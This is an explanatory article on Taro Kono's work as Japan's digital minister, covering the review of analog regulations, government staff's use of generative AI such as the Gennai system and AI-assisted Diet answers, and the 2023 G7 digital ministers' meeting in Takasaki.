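# Taro Kono on generative AI as Japan's digital minister

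## Who is Taro Kono, and what did he change as digital minister?

Taro Kono is a Japanese politician of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the conservative party that has led most of Japan's governments since 1955. He served as Minister for Digital Transformation from 10 August 2022 to 1 October 2024. During his term, government offices were reached by generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content from patterns learned from large amounts of data. ChatGPT was the best-known example. Kono urged civil servants to use generative AI, and he co-chaired a meeting of the G7's digital ministers in April 2023. Much of his work, though, concerned thousands of older legal provisions that required people to post notices on paper, submit disks or inspect things in person.

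Kono comes from a political family. His father, Yohei Kono, led the LDP and later presided over the House of Representatives, the lower house of the Diet, Japan's parliament. Taro Kono was born in Hiratsuka, south-west of Tokyo, on 10 January 1963. He entered Keio University in 1981 to study economics but soon left for the United States, where he earned a degree in foreign service from Georgetown University in 1985. As a student he worked on Senator Alan Cranston's campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination. He then spent ten years in business, first at Fuji Xerox, which sent him to Singapore, and from 1993 at Nippon Tanshi, a maker of electrical components.

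In October 1996, aged 33, Kono won the House of Representatives seat for Kanagawa's 15th district, which he still holds. In a junior post in 2002, he worked on administrative reform and "e-government". Prime Minister Shinzo Abe made him minister for administrative reform in October 2015, foreign minister in August 2017 and defence minister in September 2019. Under Abe's successor, Yoshihide Suga, Kono returned to administrative reform in September 2020 and also organised the country's COVID-19 vaccinations. Suga backed him for the party leadership in 2021, but Fumio Kishida beat him in a run-off and became prime minister. Less than a year later, Kishida made Kono digital minister. When Kishida stepped down in 2024, Kono ran again, came eighth and left the cabinet. He has been a backbencher since.

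### The Digital Agency and its share of AI policy

The digital minister heads the Digital Agency (デジタル庁), which opened on 1 September 2021 with about 600 staff, roughly 130 of them from private companies. The agency is responsible for the ministries' information systems, common standards for municipal systems, registers of basic data, and My Number, the national identity number.

Registration errors in the My Number scheme came to light in 2023, and Kishida put Kono at the centre of the response, which began with a recheck of all the data and systems involved. The minutes of a government committee on digital reform, the Digital Extraordinary Administrative Research Committee (デジタル臨時行政調査会, 2023), record a disagreement about the cause. Soichiro Takashima, the mayor of Fukuoka, blamed human error rather than the scheme itself. Yasufumi Kanemaru, who chairs the IT company Future, replied in effect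 that a competent design leaves no room for such errors, and he urged the Digital Agency to use its power over other ministries' systems more boldly.

Making rules for AI companies was not among the agency's main duties. The AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議, 2023), a panel of outside experts that advises the government, first met on 11 May 2023, and the record of that meeting shows how the ministries had divided the subject. Kishida came in person. Masanao Ozaki, a parliamentary vice-minister, sat in for Kono. One should not read much into an empty chair, since the education minister sent a deputy too, but the ministers also submitted written statements, and these are more telling:

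- Sanae Takaichi, then minister for science and technology policy in the Cabinet Office and now prime minister, wrote about research strength and the leakage of sensitive technology.
- Takeaki Matsumoto, the communications minister, claimed the G7 talks on AI governance, language research at a national institute and public education about AI.
- Yasutoshi Nishimura, the economy minister, promised computing power and support for Japanese companies that build large language models.
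- Kono named two tasks for his agency: finding and introducing uses of AI in government, together with the Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs, and putting the government's data into a form that AI can use.

Kishida left the coordination to one of his own advisers, Hideki Murai. As digital minister, Kono was therefore responsible for the government's own use of AI and the data it supplied. He also spoke as a prominent cabinet member about how the law should treat AI companies, but his colleagues held most of the relevant powers.

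### The review of analog regulations

Kono had more leverage over existing law. "Analog regulations" is the Japanese term for legal provisions that require paper, physical media, attendance in person or visual inspection where digital means would do. The Digital Agency's overview of the campaign against them, *アナログ規制の見直しに係る取組の概要について* (2024), traces it to November 2021, nine months before Kono took office, when the government set up the committee on digital reform. A month later the committee adopted five "digital principles". The first says that procedures requiring documents, visual inspection or attendance in person should become digital from end to end and automated by default. In June 2022 the committee adopted a plan to bring existing law into line with these principles within three years.

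The work sped up after Kono became digital minister. Kishida chaired the committee, and Kono was one of its two vice-chairs. In October 2022 the committee brought the deadline forward by a year, to June 2024. In December it published *デジタル原則を踏まえたアナログ規制の見直しに係る工程表* (2022), a work plan with a schedule for each provision.

The officials searched more than 40,000 laws, orders and other instruments for seven kinds of duty, and separately for rules that named floppy disks or other recording media. They found 9,669 provisions, including 42 that business groups had complained about. In May 2023 the government added 2,536 more from notices and circulars, the instructions that ministries send out to explain how to apply the law. That makes 12,205. About a third needed no change, in some cases because they already allowed digital means. The Digital Agency's *アナログ規制見直しの取組状況* (2025) breaks the total down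 as follows, as of 30 September 2025:

| Kind of rule | What it demanded | Found | Needing change | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection by eye | Someone goes and looks, or keeps watch | 3,546 | 1,998 | 1,976 |
| On-site audit | Someone checks documents or buildings on the spot | 161 | 141 | 141 |
| Periodic inspection | Checks at fixed intervals | 1,495 | 1,173 | 1,162 |
| Presence or exclusive duty | A person stays on site or holds no second post | 1,371 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
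| In-person training | Courses in a classroom | 627 | 597 | 585 |
| Posting on paper | A notice or certificate on a wall | 1,119 | 865 | 780 |
| Viewing by visit | A trip to an office to read public records | 1,748 | 1,291 | 1,280 |
| Recording media | Floppy disks and the like | 2,095 | 1,034 | 1,034 |
| Other business requests | Various | 43 | 43 | 39 |
| Total | | 12,205 | 8,162 | 8,017 |

Officials then graded the provisions by how much use of technology they allowed. A manual that the Digital Agency (2023) wrote for local governments explains the grades for inspections. In phase 1, the law requires a person to be on site, or does not make clear whether an alternative is allowed. In phase 2, cameras, drones or sensors collect the information remotely and a person judges it. In phase 3, software, including AI, supports or takes over the judging. In phases 2 and 3, a person still visits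 in the limited cases where only a human can decide. Officials assigned each provision a current phase, a target phase, a deadline and a method of amendment. The rule on maintaining river works, for instance, was to move from phase 1 to phase 3 by March 2023.

Ministries made most of the amendments without going to the Diet, by rewriting their own ordinances or issuing notices that digital means were acceptable. Only the rules on paper notices and recording media required much legislation, and the government combined those changes in a single act, which the Diet passed in June 2023. The act also requires the state to keep adjusting its rules as technology develops.

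The agency has also checked draft bills since August 2022 to keep out new analog rules. In the 62 bills for the Diet's 2024 ordinary session, it found 79 possible analog rules and secured a digital alternative for 76. The other three concerned on-site inspections, which the agency accepted had to be done in person because the people being inspected might evade inspectors or destroy evidence.

Inspectors who are allowed to use new technology also need to know what to buy. To help them, the agency first published a "technology map" in October 2023, which matches types of duty with technologies that could perform them. An accompanying product catalogue had 196 entries by September 2024, 84 of them from small firms.

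By 10 September 2024, three weeks before Kono left office, ministries had dealt with 7,835, or 96 percent, of the provisions that needed change. They had stayed slightly ahead of target until the end of 2023 but then had to hurry, dealing with nearly 2,300 provisions between the March and June 2024 counts.

### A bridge inspection, before and after

Road bridge inspection is one example of such a change. The old rule, classed as phase 1, required an inspector to examine the structure by eye from close up, which could mean restricting traffic. The land ministry then revised its inspection guidelines to allow digital technology. One municipality began using drones, and the Digital Agency's *各府省庁DXの更なる効果発現に向けた依頼事項について* (2025) reports that the municipality paid contractors less, finished inspections faster and no longer had to restrict traffic.

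A bridge inspection is at phase 2 if a drone takes the pictures, so no one has to climb, but an engineer still studies them and decides whether a crack matters. The agency's manual describes phase 3 as using AI to diagnose the condition of bridges and tunnels, along with three-dimensional models of them.

Flood damage assessment comes closer to that. After a flood, households need a certificate of the damage to their homes, which officials used to assess on the ground. Guidelines from May 2024 allow them to film a whole district by drone, build a 3D model, calculate the water depth with software, and grade the area's houses together. A companion handbook recommends AI analysis of satellite images for a first estimate of how many houses were flooded, to help plan the survey.

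### Floppy disks and seals

The rules on floppy disks drew more attention than they deserved. Of the 2,095 provisions that specified recording media, 1,061 could stay as they were, and ministries had changed the other 1,034 by September 2024. Some amendments only struck out a term, such as "flexible disk" in the ordinance on medical fee claims, which had listed it among the ways a clinic could submit its bills. Others gave applicants the right to file online, as with reports on soil contamination.

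The campaign against personal seals, the carved stamps that Japanese people press on forms in place of a signature, came earlier, during Kono's second spell as administrative reform minister from September 2020 to October 2021. He later took it as a model, telling the committee in May 2023 that the government was writing a manual for municipalities, as it had for seals. But Tatsuya Wakao (若生, 2023), in *地方公共団体におけるアナログ規制の点検・見直しの在り方（下）*, compared the two manuals and judged the analog review far harder for local governments, because it is much less clear what to look for and how to judge it.

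### Did the review prepare the ground for AI?

On 30 May 2023, Kono told the committee that the review had so far been about bringing a minus back to zero, and that work suited to the age of AI, going from zero to a plus, would come next.

The table supports his claim. Visual inspections, audits and periodic checks account for 3,312 of the 8,162 provisions that needed change, about two in five. In these, a camera or an image classifier might do something that the law used to reserve for people. A larger group, 3,787 provisions, concerns paper notices, visits to read records, classroom courses and disks. Changing those saves trips and postage, and has little to do with AI. Some of the changes keep the paper. Since March 2024, for example, ferry operators have had to publish their fares on a website in addition to the old notice. The remaining rules mostly require someone to be present, and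 changing them typically lets a care home manager work from home for part of the week, or lets one person hold two posts.

Some revised inspection rules allow only limited use of technology. The Digital Agency's *デジタル原則を踏まえたアナログ規制の見直しに係る工程表のフォローアップ* (2024) includes a rule that nightlife businesses must keep late customers from becoming a nuisance. In March 2024, the police said that web cameras could be used alongside human patrols, and the agency counts this provision as completed.

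Safety was the main reason for going slowly. About 1,000 provisions needed technical tests first, and Kono had them grouped by technology (drones, sensors, AI) so that one trial could cover many rules. The Digital Agency took on 457 and ran 32 trials in fiscal year 2023. The responsible ministries handled the other 586. By September 2024, they had found the technology usable for 232 and unsuitable for 94, were still testing 39, and had run no tests for 221. Yet the agency reported the review of 576 of these provisions as finished. A review could therefore count as finished even if it found the technology unsuitable. That seems a respectable outcome, but it means that the 98 percent in the headline figure does not measure automation.

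Ministries that agreed often attached conditions. Waterworks, for example, may rely on instruments that measure raw water continuously if the instruments are properly maintained. The dispute over fire alarms was about jobs. Katsuya Uenoyama, who runs the AI company PKSHA Technology, described it to the Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council (デジタル行財政改革会議, 2023), which took over from the committee in October 2023, again with Kono as a vice-chair. He said resistance eased once the plan was to keep the inspector and supply a device that sends photographs to experts elsewhere.

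The review could not answer the objection about liability, because removing the words "by eye" from an ordinance does not decide who is at fault when a camera misses a crack. Tomoko Namba, who chairs the internet company DeNA, warned the committee in May 2023 that as long as the law leaves final responsibility with a human, Japan cannot have fully self-driving cars or end the duty to keep a qualified person on site. Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, added in writing that the government urgently had to work out who pays when AI causes damage and how to audit automated decisions for discrimination. Uenoyama said in October that AI will never be right every time, that a self-driving car will have an accident sooner or later, and that the state should settle in advance who is responsible.

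Kono's data plans are better evidence that he prepared for AI. The same May 2023 presentation included a plan for common registers of companies, land and addresses, so that a firm that moves would report the change once and every office would have it. He estimated that the company and land registers would save about 200 billion yen.

### The review in 2026

By 30 September 2025, only 145 national provisions were outstanding, 85 of them about paper notices. The Digital Agency published a further follow-up on 17 August 2026, and on 28 September it stopped updating its public *Review of analog regulations Status Dashboard*. The list of updates in the agency's *Efforts to review analog regulations* shows that the checks on new bills continue.

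Local government is much further behind. Many everyday rules are based on municipal ordinances, which the national review could not change. According to a Digital Agency survey (2025), 404 of 1,788 local governments were conducting their own reviews at the end of March 2025, including 43 of the 47 prefectures but only about a fifth of the municipalities. Of the 404, 59 percent expected to finish by fiscal year 2026.

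It is also unclear whether people are using the new freedom. In May 2025 the agency passed on a complaint from local governments that news of the changes did not always reach the people doing the work, and it found few ministries that had explained them well. Outside experts who assessed the agency's policies asked for measurable results. According to the communications ministry's *デジタル庁における政策評価の結果及び政策への反映状況*, the agency responded by surveying how far local governments had got with their reviews, which does not measure the hours or money saved. By June 2026, in *各府省庁AX/DXの更なる効果発現に向けた依頼事項について* (2026), the agency was asking ministries to concentrate on getting technology into use. There had been some success by then, with 120 municipalities having tried or adopted a satellite service for checking farmland, which used to require walking the fields.

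News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* reports that in November 2026 the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council began to discuss rules that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles, with recommendations due around May 2027. The analog review went through laws by type of wording, mostly to decide whether a human had to be present, while the new talks start with two technologies and look for rules that obstruct them. One candidate for discussion is who is responsible when a self-driving vehicle has no driver, a question Namba and Uenoyama raised with Kono in 2023.

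## How did Kono want civil servants to use generative AI?

In April 2023, when ministries were just starting to ask whether their staff could use ChatGPT, Kono said he would love to use the technology but the government had to resolve several issues first. By June, he said its benefits would far outweigh its drawbacks for central government staff, as long as they handled data carefully.

Between those two statements he spoke to Bloomberg. According to the South China Morning Post's *He’s the guy pushing Japan to embrace AI*, he had asked ChatGPT who Kono Taro was, and it had identified him as the prime minister. "So you need to be careful," he said. But he also said Japan was eager to try new AI technologies, and that robots did not threaten its labour force because the population was shrinking. That is a fair point about the country as a whole, but an employer can still replace a particular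 clerk even when workers are scarce nationally.

In a June interview with Jiji Press, which Arab News Japan published as *Generative AI use by govt staff has “big benefit”* (2023), Kono said an official could put the full text of a government white paper into the software and get back a summary or a set of slides. He said AI might take on more and more of the routine work that is necessary but not creative, giving staff time for creative work. It might also write first drafts of the statements that ministers read out in the Diet.

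Kono had himself used ChatGPT to write a congratulatory speech for a former member of the House of Councillors, the upper house, who was to receive an honour. He thought the result very good, and noted that it mentioned the former lawmaker's admirable personality and main areas of work. This was an easier task than drafting an answer for the Diet, because a congratulatory speech can rely on conventional praise and this one was short enough for Kono to check. An answer in the Diet has to be right about policy, and opposition members will look for mistakes in it.

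### Deciding how far an answer should go

Members of the Diet tell ministries in advance what they intend to ask. Officials then write an answer, agree it with other ministries and get it approved, often late at night. 日本時事新聞's *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援* (2026) reports Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs figures for the budget committees between 27 February and 7 April 2026. On average, officials could start on the last of the day's answers at 6:28 pm and finished them all at 1:27 am. The gap was about as long while Kono was digital minister: 7 hours 16 minutes in the ordinary session of 2023 and 6 hours 30 minutes in that of 2024.

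Kono told Jiji that AI would probably draft very moderate and boring answers. He said the most important thing was deciding how deep a statement should go. If officials spent less time producing the standard text, they could spend more on whether and how far the minister should go beyond it, and debates in the Diet would become livelier.

This works only if drafting takes up a good part of the evening and officials use the time they save to let ministers say more. The second assumption seems weaker, because an official who recommends a franker answer takes a risk that an extra hour does not reduce.

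### The rules on confidential information

The government's first safeguard was to restrict what officials could type into a chatbot. On 24 April 2023, officials from several ministries met as the AI strategy team, led by Kishida's adviser Hideki Murai. They agreed to keep confidential information out of chatbots and to limit their use, according to Arab News Japan's *Japan govt starts discussing use of generative AI* (2023). The agriculture ministry had already decided to use ChatGPT.

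The Cabinet Office's official minutes of the 25-minute meeting, *第１回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), describe the outcome as a policy based on the government's existing security rules, with a formal agreement to follow in another committee. Two Digital Agency officials attended, but Kono did not. The restriction was therefore a joint decision of the ministries, although it matched the condition he set in June.

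*ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せに関するQ&A* (2024) later gave ministries guidance on the agreement about using generative AI at work. The agreement required ministries to report to the AI strategy team and get its consent. The guidance defined generative AI broadly enough to include the translation service DeepL and the image generator Stable Diffusion, but excluded software that only predicts numbers or sorts text into preset categories.

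After Kono left office, the Digital Agency worked with the economy and communications ministries on a fuller guideline for buying and using generative AI. The agency also built its own system, Gennai, which its staff have used since May 2025. Staff may enter information from the lower two of the government's three confidentiality grades. Other ministries that use Gennai set their own limits. This was a large change from 2023, when officials had to keep internal documents away from AI.

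### What the My Number errors say about careful handling

Kono's condition of careful data handling, as he described it to Jiji, covered "learning data" (the material from which a model learns), security, personal information and sensitive data in general. He set this condition in the same months that the government was dealing with the My Number errors.

People, not AI, caused those errors by making mistakes in registration and data entry that linked some identity numbers to the wrong person's records, such as health insurance details. The errors show that Kono could not take careful handling for granted, even in a scheme his own agency shared responsibility for, but they are not evidence that generative AI is unsafe.

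The 2023 restriction on chatbots relied on each official to recognise confidential material and leave it out. Kanemaru had criticised the same weakness in My Number. Gennai builds more of the protection into the system, but officials still have to judge what they may enter. In a 2026 survey, 304 of 3,078 regular users said they had been unsure what they could enter.

### Trials while Kono was minister

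In July 2023 the Mainichi newspaper reported that the government would use Microsoft's conversational AI for a year to draft Diet answers and prepare minutes. Asia Business Daily's *Writing National Assembly Response with ChatGPT*, which relays the report, puts the spending by Kono's Digital Agency at 300 million yen.

From December 2023 to March 2024, the Digital Agency ran trials with staff from central ministries and some municipalities to find out whether text-generating AI made their work more efficient. The agency concluded that it did in specific uses, and published sample prompts and test cases to help other offices decide whether to introduce it. This finding supports part of what Kono had said, but it is much weaker than his forecast of a big benefit across central government.

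### Japanese data and Japanese-made AI

Kono also worried that there was too little data in Japanese. Language models learn from text, and far more of it exists in English. He told Bloomberg that the smaller body of material in a minority language "could be skewed". If it is, a few kinds of source can have too much influence on what a model learns. He said the government was discussing creating data sets with Microsoft and other providers.

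In June Kono told Jiji that it would be better to have Japanese-made AI, because domestic development would help the market grow and the technology improve. This argument is separate from his worry about skewed data, since Japanese companies start with the same shortage of Japanese text as everyone else, and an American company can train its model on more if someone supplies it. The worry about data was a reason to collect and release more Japanese material, which was partly his agency's job. His preference for Japanese-made models was industrial policy, and the economy ministry held most of the money for that.

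His successors have pursued both aims. The Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026) lists five Japanese models from NTT Data, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks that the agency chose for a trial in Gennai. The agency wants models that suit Japanese vocabulary and respect the country's culture and values, and hopes regular government orders will support the companies. It is also buying almost 80 years of the official gazette in digital form, mainly for officials' AI tools to search. This can make answers better informed without changing what the underlying model has learned.

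For everyday work, however, officials still relied on American models. In May 2026 Gennai's chat function offered three versions of Anthropic's Claude and one model from Amazon. One of the translation tools used a Japanese product, PLaMo. The trial of domestic models on a domestic cloud service began on 10 July, according to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI*. Four days later the cabinet adopted a plan that warns against depending too much on particular companies or models, which the agency quotes in *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026). Three years after Kono's interview, his preference had become government policy, but the government was still testing whether the Japanese models were good enough.

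### How much do officials use Gennai?

The Digital Agency opened Gennai to all its staff seven months after Kono left. Its *デジタル庁職員による生成AIの利用実績* (2025) covers the first three months, May to July 2025. About 950 of some 1,200 staff used Gennai, more than 65,000 times. The agency counted each prompt as one use, so a single conversation could count as several uses.

The total of 950 includes everyone who tried Gennai even once. No more than 385 people used it in any one week. More than 150 people used it at least 100 times over the three months, while about 170 used it fewer than five times. Younger officials and specialists from the private sector were the keenest, and half of the division directors never used it. Weekly uses fell from 6,907 in late May to 3,916 in the week of 21 July. The agency suggested possible reasons for the fall, including staff transfers, busy periods and users getting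 better at writing prompts.

Much of what staff did with Gennai resembled Kono's examples. Chat was the most popular function, and many people also used Gennai to write, summarise and proofread. One official had it extract relevant passages from long government policy documents, with page numbers, which is close to Kono's idea for white papers. Slides, another of his examples, came later. In August 2025 staff were still asking the agency to add a function for making PowerPoint files. For routine work, Gennai had assistants that answered questions about the travel expenses and electronic approval systems. By 2026 it also had a tool for finding analog regulations, which Kono had spent much of his term removing.

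The system then spread to other ministries. A trial for about 180,000 officials began in May 2026, and about 100,000 of them had access by the end of that month. Access is again a poor guide to use. The agency surveyed staff between 21 August and 18 September, and 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足* (2026) gives the answers of the 6,439 people who responded:

| Use of Gennai | Respondents |
|---|---|
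| Almost every day | 669 |
| Three or four times a week | 711 |
| Once or twice a week | 1,698 |
| Hardly ever | 1,687 |
| Registered but never used it | 325 |
| Not registered | 1,349 |

Fewer than half used Gennai every week. The most common reason among the rest, given by 1,166 people, was not knowing how to use it. Another 994 regularly used a different AI service instead.

### Does it save time?

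The evidence from 2025 on how much time Gennai saved was thin. In a survey of 110 Digital Agency staff, 87 said that it made their work more efficient. Some estimated that it saved them ten minutes on each set of meeting minutes, or two hours a week on checking them. Others complained that it presented false statements as fact, or that its models were older than the ones they used at home.

Jiji Press's *Generative AI Reduces Working Hours for Japan Govt Staff* (2026) reported that government employees in the 2026 survey had cut their working hours by an average of 110 minutes a week. But the agency asked only the 3,078 respondents who used Gennai at least weekly about time saved. If the other respondents saved none, the average across all respondents falls to a little over 50 minutes. The respondents were also less than 4 percent of the officials in the trial, and they may well have been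 more interested in the tool than those who did not respond.

The time savings were also users' own estimates, not timed measurements. Users chose a range, such as one to three hours, and the agency averaged the midpoints. About 54 percent reported saving at least an hour a week, and 35 percent noticed little change. These answers are still some evidence, since people usually have some idea of whether a job has become quicker.

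One respondent reported writing guidelines in about three months without a contractor, compared with the six months to a year that contractors had taken. But 627 users said they had spent effort correcting or reworking Gennai's output, and 949 said they had received inaccurate or unreliable answers.

Officials who save time by using AI may be given more work. The survey's written comments included a worry that people who can use AI would end up with the tasks of colleagues who cannot or will not use it.

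### AI-drafted answers in the Diet

Kono's most ambitious suggestion, using AI to help draft the government's answers in the Diet, became government policy in 2026. On 3 April Hisashi Matsumoto, then digital minister, told a House of Councillors committee that the government would do this and that he wanted to be among the first. Jiji Press's *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses* links the plan to overwork, reporting that 5,121 central government employees had worked more than 100 hours of overtime in a month in fiscal 2024 and that preparing Diet answers was a major reason.

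On 27 May Matsumoto told a plenary session that Gennai had drafted the answer he was giving. Mizuho Umemura, of the opposition party Sanseito, had asked how much the government was using AI, and said that answers should not become formulaic. Matsumoto could not quantify AI's share of the work, but replied that his staff check the facts in each draft and that he gives the final approval, Digital Today reports. He argued that faster drafting with AI would give staff more time to review the content, which would make answers less formulaic and more constructive.

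Kono had conceded Umemura's point three years earlier, when he predicted that AI would write boring drafts. Matsumoto's reply is close to Kono's argument, but Matsumoto would spend the saved time mainly on checking, while Kono wanted officials to spend it deciding whether the minister should say more.

The Digital Agency released a prototype of a dedicated drafting tool on 30 October 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, the software picks out the main points of a question and suggests what officials should clarify with the member who asked it. It searches past answers and other documents that officials have loaded, writes one or more drafts, and predicts follow-up questions. It then checks the draft for contradictions with earlier answers. Officials edit the text, agree it with other ministries and approve it. The agency tells them to check drafts against the sources before adopting them, and says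 that policy judgements remain theirs.

Officials can also set how detailed an answer should be, so they now address part of Kono's question about depth before the tool writes a draft. Yet much of the design favours precedent, because the tool builds drafts from past answers, checks for departures from them, and lets officials add each finished answer to the material for the next one. That is sensible for a government that has to be consistent, but it could make Umemura's worry more likely to come true. An answer that goes further than the ministry's earlier ones still depends on an official or minister wanting to give it.

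So far the evidence shows mainly that officials want the tool. In a survey after testers had tried the prototype, about 80 percent of those who replied said they would like to use it. The Bureau's yearly figures are a better test of whether it saves time, although AI cannot shorten the wait for a member's question, and officials still have to negotiate the wording with other ministries. To find out whether the answers improve, someone would have to compare their content before and after. The agency plans to launch the tool fully for the ordinary Diet session in January 2027 and to survey Gennai users a second time at about the same time.

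## What did the G7 ministers agree on AI in Takasaki, and what was Kono's part?

The digital and technology ministers of the G7 met in Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo, on 29 and 30 April 2023. Japan held the G7 presidency that year, and three of its ministers chaired the meeting: Kono, Takeaki Matsumoto from the communications ministry and Yasutoshi Nishimura from the economy ministry. Ministers and officials from the other six G7 countries and the European Union attended, as did guests from India, Indonesia, Ukraine and five international organisations, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). According to the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), the meeting covered six themes: cross-border data flows, digital infrastructure, internet governance, emerging technologies, AI, and competition in digital markets.

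AI dominated the talks. Someone in the room told the Yomiuri Shimbun, a daily newspaper, that every minister had spoken about it, according to the English version of the report carried by Asia News Network (2023). Recent events in Europe contributed to this focus. EU lawmakers had reached a preliminary deal on a new draft of their AI Act on the Thursday before the meeting, Reuters reported in Carrier Management. The next day, Italy lifted a ban on ChatGPT that it had imposed a month earlier over personal data.

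Kono had spent months preparing to discuss data flows. Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT), which Shinzo Abe put forward at Davos in 2019, is Japan's proposal that data should cross borders freely while governments protect privacy, security and intellectual property. *Business Trip to US, Europe, and Devos* (Kono, 2023) describes his tour of five Western capitals in January 2023 to discuss it with his G7 counterparts. The day before the Takasaki meeting, while Kono had business in the Diet, a robot modelled on him presented his views on fax machines, floppy disks and DFFT to a conference audience. According to the Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gumma* (2023), data flows came up in all seven of his bilateral meetings in Takasaki, and AI in four.

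Kono raised AI at the opening session. *G-7 ministers agree on 5 principles to govern AI, emerging tech* (Donican Lam, 2023) quotes him as saying that AI could make government and business more productive but also "create unexpected challenges to democracy".

### What the ministers agreed on AI

Near the end of the declaration, the ministers reaffirmed the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which are voluntary guidance on trustworthy AI. They opposed any use of AI to undermine democratic values, suppress free expression or threaten human rights. They also wanted more international technical standards, which cover such things as how to measure a system's performance, and wanted the private sector to lead in writing them.

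The ministers agreed that AI rules should be "risk-based". Broadly, this means stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm, but governments judge harm in different ways. Hiroki Habuka compares two of them in *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS. Under the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, lawmakers sort uses into four classes in advance. For example, they treat social scoring by governments as unacceptable, and AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk if it could endanger lives. Under the framework of NIST, the American standards institute, an organisation assesses how likely each system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be.

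Software that controls the pumps at a waterworks could be classed as high-risk in the EU because of its purpose alone. An American operator using the NIST framework might study that particular system and conclude that the risk was small. Habuka suspects that the meaning of "risk-based" they share is little more than the ordinary principle that regulation should be necessary and proportionate. If so, governments with very different plans could all agree to it.

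The ministers let each country choose its own policy instruments, writing that these "may vary across G7 members" and that rules should suit their technical, social and cultural setting. The EU could therefore go ahead with a binding law while Japan relied on guidance. The ministers asked instead for interoperability, which in AI governance means making different countries' rules and tools work together without making them identical.

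The ministers agreed mainly to keep discussing generative AI. They wanted to take stock of it soon and suggested five topics: governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. They did not settle, for instance, whether a company may train a model on copyrighted books or must label what the model produces.

The ministers also adopted an action plan on interoperability, published as an annex of five short paragraphs. They agreed to encourage companies, researchers and others to help write technical standards and then use them. They would try to hold a workshop where experts could compare ways of assessing risk, auditing systems and perhaps certifying them. They would also work on measures of trustworthiness with the OECD, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative that runs practical AI projects, and encourage developing countries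 to adopt the OECD principles. The plan has no deadlines or budget and names no standard for members to adopt.

News reports also emphasized five principles that the ministers had agreed on for emerging technologies in general: the rule of law, due process, democracy, human rights and making use of opportunities for innovation. These principles are too broad to settle an argument about AI rules.

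### How "consistent rules" became "interoperability"

Japan's drafts had been more ambitious than the final text. *G7 digital ministers to adopt action plan on AI* (2023), a Yomiuri report of 20 April available through Asia News Network, described one in which the G7 aimed for coherent governance of AI, with shared evaluation criteria. After the meeting, the newspaper reported that drafts from mid-April had committed the G7 to aim for consistent AI rules, and that negotiators had also considered a call to assess AI models under common standards. European governments strongly resisted the aim of consistent rules, and the EU wanted to describe talks between governments on AI rules as a "long-term goal". In the end the ministers left out both passages and, at Japan's initiative, added the word "interoperability".

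The Yomiuri relied on unnamed sources for much of this, but it had obtained the drafts, and the final declaration fits its account. The declaration does not include consistent rules as an aim. Negotiators had considered common standards, but the ministers wrote only that tools for trustworthy AI can allow "comparable assessment" of systems.

Europe had reason to object to a G7 promise of consistent rules. Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, expected a political agreement on the AI Act that year. Japan and the United States were wary of regulation, and the promise would have given them grounds to ask for a weaker act. The Yomiuri understood that European officials feared this.

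Japan lost a possible check on European law but remained free to set its own AI rules. Nishimura had said before the meeting that he wanted "agile or flexible governance, rather than preemptive, catch-all regulation". Consistent rules might have resembled the EU's, since the EU already had a detailed draft.

Interoperability could also help Japanese exporters. Suppose a company sells software that finds cracks in bridges. If Japan and the EU both accept the same method of measuring how often such software misses a crack, the company can test it once and use the result in both places. It would still have to obey European law there, including any duty that Japan does not impose. Habuka points out that the G7 did not explain how technical standards should relate to regulation. Companies could face conflicting demands if the standards do not match each country's rules and liability law.

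Europe was not uniformly strict. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French digital minister, told Reuters that pausing AI development was the wrong response, and that France would provide some exceptions for small developers under the EU's new law.

The Yomiuri credited Japan with the compromise but did not name a minister. Nishimura had set out Japan's aim beforehand, and Matsumoto summed up the AI agreement for reporters, according to The Spokesman-Review's *G-7 digital ministers pledge to promote safe, ‘responsible AI’*. Matsumoto said the ministers recognised the need to both encourage AI and set appropriate rules. Kono shares responsibility for the outcome as a joint chair, but these reports do not show that he negotiated the AI wording.

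### Kono's closing statement

Kono, in *April 30th Press Conference*, devoted most of his closing statement to DFFT. He announced that the ministers had agreed to set up a permanent body for it, which he described as the world's first international organisation on data to combine governments and the private sector. It would deal with four problems:

- laws that make companies keep data inside a country
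- governments' access to data that companies hold
- differences between countries' data protection systems
- the sharing of data between companies and across borders.

Japan had proposed two projects for the new body. One was an international database of data regulations, where businesses could look up each country's requirements. The other was a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies could try out new technology for protecting personal information under a regulator's supervision.

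The declaration calls the body the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP). Kono's English blog calls it "Institutional Arrangements for Interoperability (IAP)", which does not match the abbreviation and is probably a translation error.

Near the end, Kono said that a generative AI model using data tainted by misinformation can produce fake news and other output that causes chaos in society. He added that if people mishandle data, AI may accidentally breach privacy and even violate human rights. He concluded that DFFT becomes more important as generative AI becomes more capable. At the Hiroshima summit in May, Kishida similarly told the other leaders that putting DFFT into practice would help build trustworthy AI.

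The argument is strongest on privacy. Developers may gather data in many countries, and a patient's record that lawfully leaves a French hospital still needs protection in a Japanese data centre. Rules on data transfers can require that protection and make someone answerable for it, and they can do something similar for copyrighted work. Habuka makes the related point that an AI system can be transparent and its makers accountable only if people can trust the data behind it.

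False source data is a harder case for Kono. The "trust" in DFFT covers privacy, security and intellectual property, not truth, and both false and accurate news stories can lawfully cross borders. Better records of where data came from would help developers leave out unreliable sources, but someone would still have to decide which sources are unreliable.

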